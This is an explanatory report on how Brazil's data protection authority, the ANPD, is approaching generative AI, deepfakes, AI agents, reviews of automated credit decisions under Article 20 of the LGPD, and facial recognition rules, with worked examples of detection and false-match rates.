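They illustrate the problem with an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of about 12.8 billion image-text pairs for AI research. Hong and colleagues examined about 0.1% of it and found thousands of examples of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and recognisable faces. They also found CVs, some of which gave the person's race or disability. The dataset's creators had tried to remove personal data with automatic filters, but the filters did not catch all of it.

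Much of the process of making a deepfake involves personal data, as one face-swapping method shows. A developer trains a shared encoder to compress pictures of two people into numbers describing features such as expression and pose, and trains two decoders, each to rebuild one person's face from those numbers. The developer then encodes a video of the first person and runs it through the second person's decoder, which produces a video with the second person's face and the first person's movements. Newer diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

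### Who gets hurt, and why detection is unreliable

Deepfakes have legitimate uses, such as restoring the voices of people who can no longer speak. But a 2023 analysis by Security Hero found that 98% of the deepfakes in circulation were pornographic and 99% of the victims were women. Alkmin and colleagues cite this analysis but note that Security Hero is not a research institution. In Brazil, the online safety group SaferNet documented 16 cases in schools between 2023 and 2025, with 72 victims and 57 perpetrators. The real number is probably higher, because these are only the cases SaferNet found.

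Fraud is another major use. One gang put the fashion model Gisele Bündchen in fake advertisements for a free anti-wrinkle kit, charged customers for delivery and never sent the kit. Police traced more than R$20 million moving through the group. Other criminals clone a person's voice from a few seconds of audio and use it to ask an older relative for money.

Detection software looks for traces of manipulation, such as inconsistent lighting or lip movements that do not match the sound. One type achieved 94% accuracy in research that Alkmin and colleagues cite, but even at that accuracy, most warnings can be false when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 videos on a platform are fake, a detector that is right 94% of the time about both real and fake videos would catch 94 fakes but also flag 594 genuine videos. About six in seven of its warnings would be wrong.

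Detectors often face worse conditions in practice. Social networks compress videos, which can erase the traces detectors look for, and detectors struggle with methods absent from their training data. They may also work less well on ordinary people if developers trained them mainly on celebrities. Moraes and Batista tested three online tools in 2025 and found that none reliably separated fake from authentic material. Their results were uncertain even for genuine television footage. Alkmin and colleagues therefore recommend combining software with human review, watermarks, and records of where a file came from and who has edited it.

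The LGPD can apply to deepfakes before anyone publishes them, because it covers collecting faces and voices, training the model and creating a fake about an identifiable person. For high-risk uses, the ANPD's study recommends documented risk assessments, limits on how long companies keep data and, where appropriate, a formal data protection impact report. The law is less helpful when the perpetrator is anonymous or abroad.

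Other rules fill some of the gaps. A May 2026 decree on protecting women online prohibits internet services from using AI to generate intimate content of other people, and requires AI services to block requests for it. According to IAPP's *Beyond detection*, that decree and another from the same month gave the ANPD the power to assess platforms' overall behavior.

### The study on AI agents

In July 2026, the ANPD and the United Nations Development Programme advertised for a consultant to study AI agents and personal data protection. TeleSíntese's *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital* (2026) reported that the study would cover technical and regulatory questions and support new rules, guidance and enforcement. Applications were open from 7 to 26 July, and the contract offered R$82,846.72 for up to 120 days.

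AI agents are a natural next subject, because the generative AI volume mostly assumes that a person decides what to put in a prompt. An agent with access to someone's email could find a medical report, summarise it and send it to another service without the user choosing to share it. The consultant will have to consider who is responsible for that decision, and whether permission to "organise my inbox" is specific enough to cover it.

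## Preparing rules on automated decisions and biometrics

The ANPD is preparing rules on biometric data and on Article 20 of the LGPD, which covers reviews of automated decisions and leaves several terms undefined. The agency's studies explain how the LGPD might apply to AI, but a company that receives a request under Article 20 needs to know exactly what it has to do.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, Rosa applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's system gives her a score of 480, below its cut-off of 500, and recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file, sees the recommendation and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later.

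It is unclear whether the bank made this decision "solely" by automated means. If any human involvement is enough to escape Article 20, the bank can avoid the article by having a clerk approve the score without considering the case. If the clerk must really consider the case, the ANPD needs a way to verify that. It could check whether the clerk saw the data behind the score, had the authority to overrule it and ever did so. If the score came from a credit bureau, Rosa might have nobody to ask for a review, because the bureau could argue that it made no decision and the bank could argue that a person made it.

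The LGPD originally required a human to carry out the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement in December 2018. Congress voted to restore it in 2019, but the president vetoed the change. If the bank can automate the review, it might run the same model on the same data and get 480 again. An automated review would help Rosa only if it used new information, corrected data or a different method.

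She would also need a useful explanation. "Your score was too low" would give her nothing to challenge. If the bank told her that a missed payment in March had lowered her score, she could show that she had paid. She would not need the model's formula, which the bank has some reason to keep secret, since rivals could copy it and applicants could try to game it. But a bank that defined its trade secrets broadly enough could refuse to mention the missed payment.

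Rosa might not know there was anything to review. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) objected that a guide for Brazilian users of AI assumed people would recognise an automated decision, such as a digital bank's refusal of credit, when it is not always clear that a decision was automated.

### The call for contributions

The ANPD opened a call for contributions on AI and automated decisions on 6 November 2024. It planned to close the call on 5 December but extended it by 50 days, to 24 January 2025 (ANPD, 2024). The 15 questions came in four blocks, covering the LGPD's principles, the legal bases for using data, people's rights, and good practice and governance. Three questions were directly about Article 20.

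In Technical Note 12/2025, ANPD (2025) counted 124 respondents. Half were individuals, a quarter were private companies, 22% were third-sector organisations and 3% were public institutions. These labels understate the influence of organisations that handle personal data. Seventy respondents said they were answering for such an organisation, which is more than all the companies, third-sector organisations and public institutions combined, so some of those counted as individuals must have been doing so.

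ANPD staff signed the note on 3 April 2025, and the agency published it on 15 May, according to Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*. For each question, the staff listed points of agreement and disagreement. They rarely gave numbers and did not name the respondents behind each view, so readers usually cannot tell how many respondents held a position attributed to "some contributions".

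### Where the respondents agreed and divided

Respondents largely agreed that a decision is still "solely" automated unless human participation is significant. A person who merely endorses the algorithm's result so that the company can avoid Article 20 would not count. On this view, Rosa could probably still request a review despite the clerk's click. Respondents disagreed about intermediate decisions, such as a bureau's credit score. In two contributions, respondents wanted Article 20 to cover these decisions if they could influence the final outcome, while others thought such decisions affected no one.

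Respondents also broadly agreed that an explanation should avoid technical language and help people challenge a decision. People should be able to understand the reasoning behind a decision, but not necessarily the mathematics. Respondents disagreed about how much detail this requires and what counts as a trade secret. Some suggested audits to check companies' claims of secrecy.

The sharpest division was over human review. Brasscom, a trade association of technology companies, argued that the LGPD, unlike European law, does not provide for it. Brasscom also wanted a narrow definition of the decisions that Article 20 covers, excluding recommendations, inferences, generated content and any process in which someone weighs and interprets the system's result before applying it. It proposed that the ANPD focus on cases such as discrimination, the loss of access to essential services and lasting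 obstacles to exercising rights.

It is unclear whether Rosa could request a review under Brasscom's proposal, which gave education, health and transport as examples of essential services, but not credit. This omission is hard to reconcile with Article 20, which expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile. Brasscom accepted that companies must give people enough understandable information to request a review and recognise discrimination. But it also wanted to protect the "methodologies" used to process data, a term broad enough to include much of what Rosa would need to know.

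At the other extreme, one contributor cited in the ANPD's note demanded that a human meaningfully review and approve every automated decision that affects someone's life, even minimally. Others wanted human review only for decisions with a serious impact, such as those on loans or jobs. One said an effective review needs a deadline, a means of appeal and an impartial reviewer with access to all the relevant information.

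Opponents of compulsory human review warned that it would be expensive and could make some businesses unviable. They also pointed out that human reviewers have their own biases and may trust the machine too much. These are reasons to train reviewers and give them real authority, but they do not show that a second automated check would be fairer.

The president's veto strengthens the case against requiring human review, because a regulator cannot easily restore by rule a requirement that the law no longer contains. The ANPD could still require every review to consider the person's own arguments and evidence, which would rule out simply rerunning the model. Even Brasscom, in its answer on customer service channels, said human supervision or review was essential for these channels to be effective, particularly in exceptional cases. The two sides therefore disagree more about making human review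 a legal requirement than about whether it is useful.

Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who proposed the sandbox's final rules, had studied this question before the consultation. In *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, Wimmer and Doneda (2021) investigated what might make human intervention in an automated process necessary.

Respondents also disagreed about whether Article 20 applies to generative AI. Some argued that a language model only predicts the next word or phrase and so makes no decision. This may be true of the model alone, but a bank that used its answers to approve or refuse loans would be making decisions with it.

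The other questions in the call covered problems from the ANPD's earlier generative AI study. Most respondents accepted legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for training AI on non-sensitive personal data. Opinions on scraping ranged from allowing it under conditions to rejecting it as unethical. Some respondents thought deleting personal data after training was technically unfeasible, while others wanted developers to build systems that allowed corrections. Several told the ANPD to wait for bill 2338/2023, the proposed AI law, before adding its own requirements.

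### What the answers can tell a regulator

A consultation like this can help a regulator find arguments and practical problems it may not have considered, such as the intermediate score. Respondents can also show that a term such as "trade secret" means different things to different companies.

The answers cannot show how common an opinion is among Brazilians, because the respondents chose to take part. Of the 115 respondents from Brazil, 61% were from the Southeast and only 4% from the Northeast, where about a quarter of the population lives. Another 15% did not give a region. Lawyers were the largest professional group among individual respondents. People who do not know that a machine refused them a loan are among those to whom Article 20 matters most, but they are especially unlikely to respond.

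A consultation cannot establish facts such as how many loans banks refuse automatically, how often a review changes the result, or what a human review costs. The ANPD would need data from companies to test the claim that compulsory human review would make businesses unviable. It could collect some through inspections or the impact assessment that normally comes before a rule. The sandbox's transparency tests may help with explanations, but none of the three participants makes lending decisions.

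### From a face to a template

Facial recognition can lead to automated decisions too. If Rosa's banking app rejects her selfie and locks her account, she will have the same questions about review and explanation.

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a picture and adjusts for its position. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones from pictures of different people. The software reports a match when the similarity between two templates passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, it makes fewer false matches but rejects more genuine users.

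Rosa's app performs verification, comparing her face with one stored template to check that she is who she claims to be. In identification, the software searches a whole database of templates to find out who someone is. The more templates it searches, the more likely a false match becomes.

For example, suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief holding Rosa's phone would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing as her. But if a football stadium used the same system to compare every spectator with a list of 10,000 banned fans, nearly 10% of innocent spectators would match someone on the list, assuming the errors were independent. A crowd of 40,000 would produce about 3,800 false alerts. The stadium could set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more of the banned fans.

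An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. If the rate of false matches were ten times higher for one group, about 63% of its innocent members would set off an alert at the same stadium. Such a difference can arise if developers train a system on too few faces from that group. A regulator therefore needs error rates for each group and for the way an organisation will use the system.

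People can't change their faces as they would a stolen password, and cameras can record them without their knowledge. Biometric data is sensitive under the LGPD, so companies can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process it. The law allows them to process sensitive data to prevent fraud when identifying and authenticating registered users in electronic systems, which fits a banking app better than a camera scanning a crowd.

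### The biometrics project

The ANPD published its Technology Radar study *Biometria e reconhecimento facial* in 2024. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), the agency's progress report on its rule-making, draws on that study to describe how facial recognition has spread to schools, border control, football stadiums and financial transactions. It notes that the technology can improve security and prevent fraud, but that errors can harm people and have discriminatory effects on vulnerable groups. The ANPD has dealt with facial recognition in Paraná's schools separately, as an enforcement case.

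The agency began work on a biometrics rule in June 2024 and ran a call for contributions from 2 June to 1 August 2025. Its staff summarised the answers in Technical Note 23/2025. On 2 December, the ANPD held a webinar where civil society, companies and the federal government discussed the disputed points. Machado and Vieira reported that by 30 June 2026, staff were still defining the project's scope and the problems it should solve.

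In its proposed agenda for 2027 and 2028, the ANPD narrows the project to facial recognition, particularly for access control, security and fraud prevention. This would let the agency concentrate on the most contested uses, but would leave fingerprint and voice recognition without specific rules.

### How far the rules have come

The ANPD's documents differ in legal force. Technical notes and Radar studies are not binding. Technical notes contain staff analysis, though Technical Note 12/2025 mostly reports other people's opinions. Staff also propose draft rules, which the board may change or reject. Companies acquire new duties only when the board approves a binding resolution. The board can also approve guides, which explain how the ANPD interprets the law without adding to it.

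The agency tracks its projects in a two-year regulatory agenda and counts a phase as fulfilled when work starts on time, whether or not that work produces a rule. The AI project began in May 2024 and was on schedule by this measure. But of the 16 projects that Machado and Vieira reviewed, only the one on guidelines for a national data protection policy had received the board's final approval by 30 June 2026.

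ANPD (2026) opened the draft of the next agenda for comment from 1 September to 16 October 2026. The draft appears to split the AI project in two, with one rule on generative AI and another on reviewing automated decisions:

| Subject | Position on 30 June 2026 | Proposed next steps |
|---|---|---|
| People's rights under the LGPD, including Article 20 | Draft rule written and impact assessment published; board still to decide on a public consultation | Final approval in the first half of 2027 |
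| Facial recognition | Call for contributions on biometrics finished; scope still undecided | Consultation in the first half of 2027, approval in the second |
| Generative AI and data protection | Part of the AI project; staff writing a draft | Impact assessment in the second half of 2027, consultation and approval in 2028 |
| Review of automated decisions | Part of the AI project; staff writing a draft | Impact assessment in the first half of 2028, consultation in the second; no approval date |

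If the board keeps this timetable, the agency will probably not issue a final rule on reviewing automated decisions before 2029, about five years after the project began. The delay may be partly due to the agency's new responsibilities, since nine of the 17 proposed projects concern children's rights and online safety. The facial recognition timetable looks optimistic, because the project's scope was still unsettled in June 2026.

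The rule on people's rights could help Rosa sooner. The ANPD wants it to standardise the procedures and deadlines for answering requests, and it covers Article 20. The later project would address when to require human intervention and how much companies must explain. In the meantime, people can take these disputes to court. The ANPD noted that Brazilian courts, including higher courts, had already ruled on automated decisions in cases about ride-hailing apps. Judges may answer some of the questions the agency asked the public in 2024 before it finishes its own rule on automated decisions.
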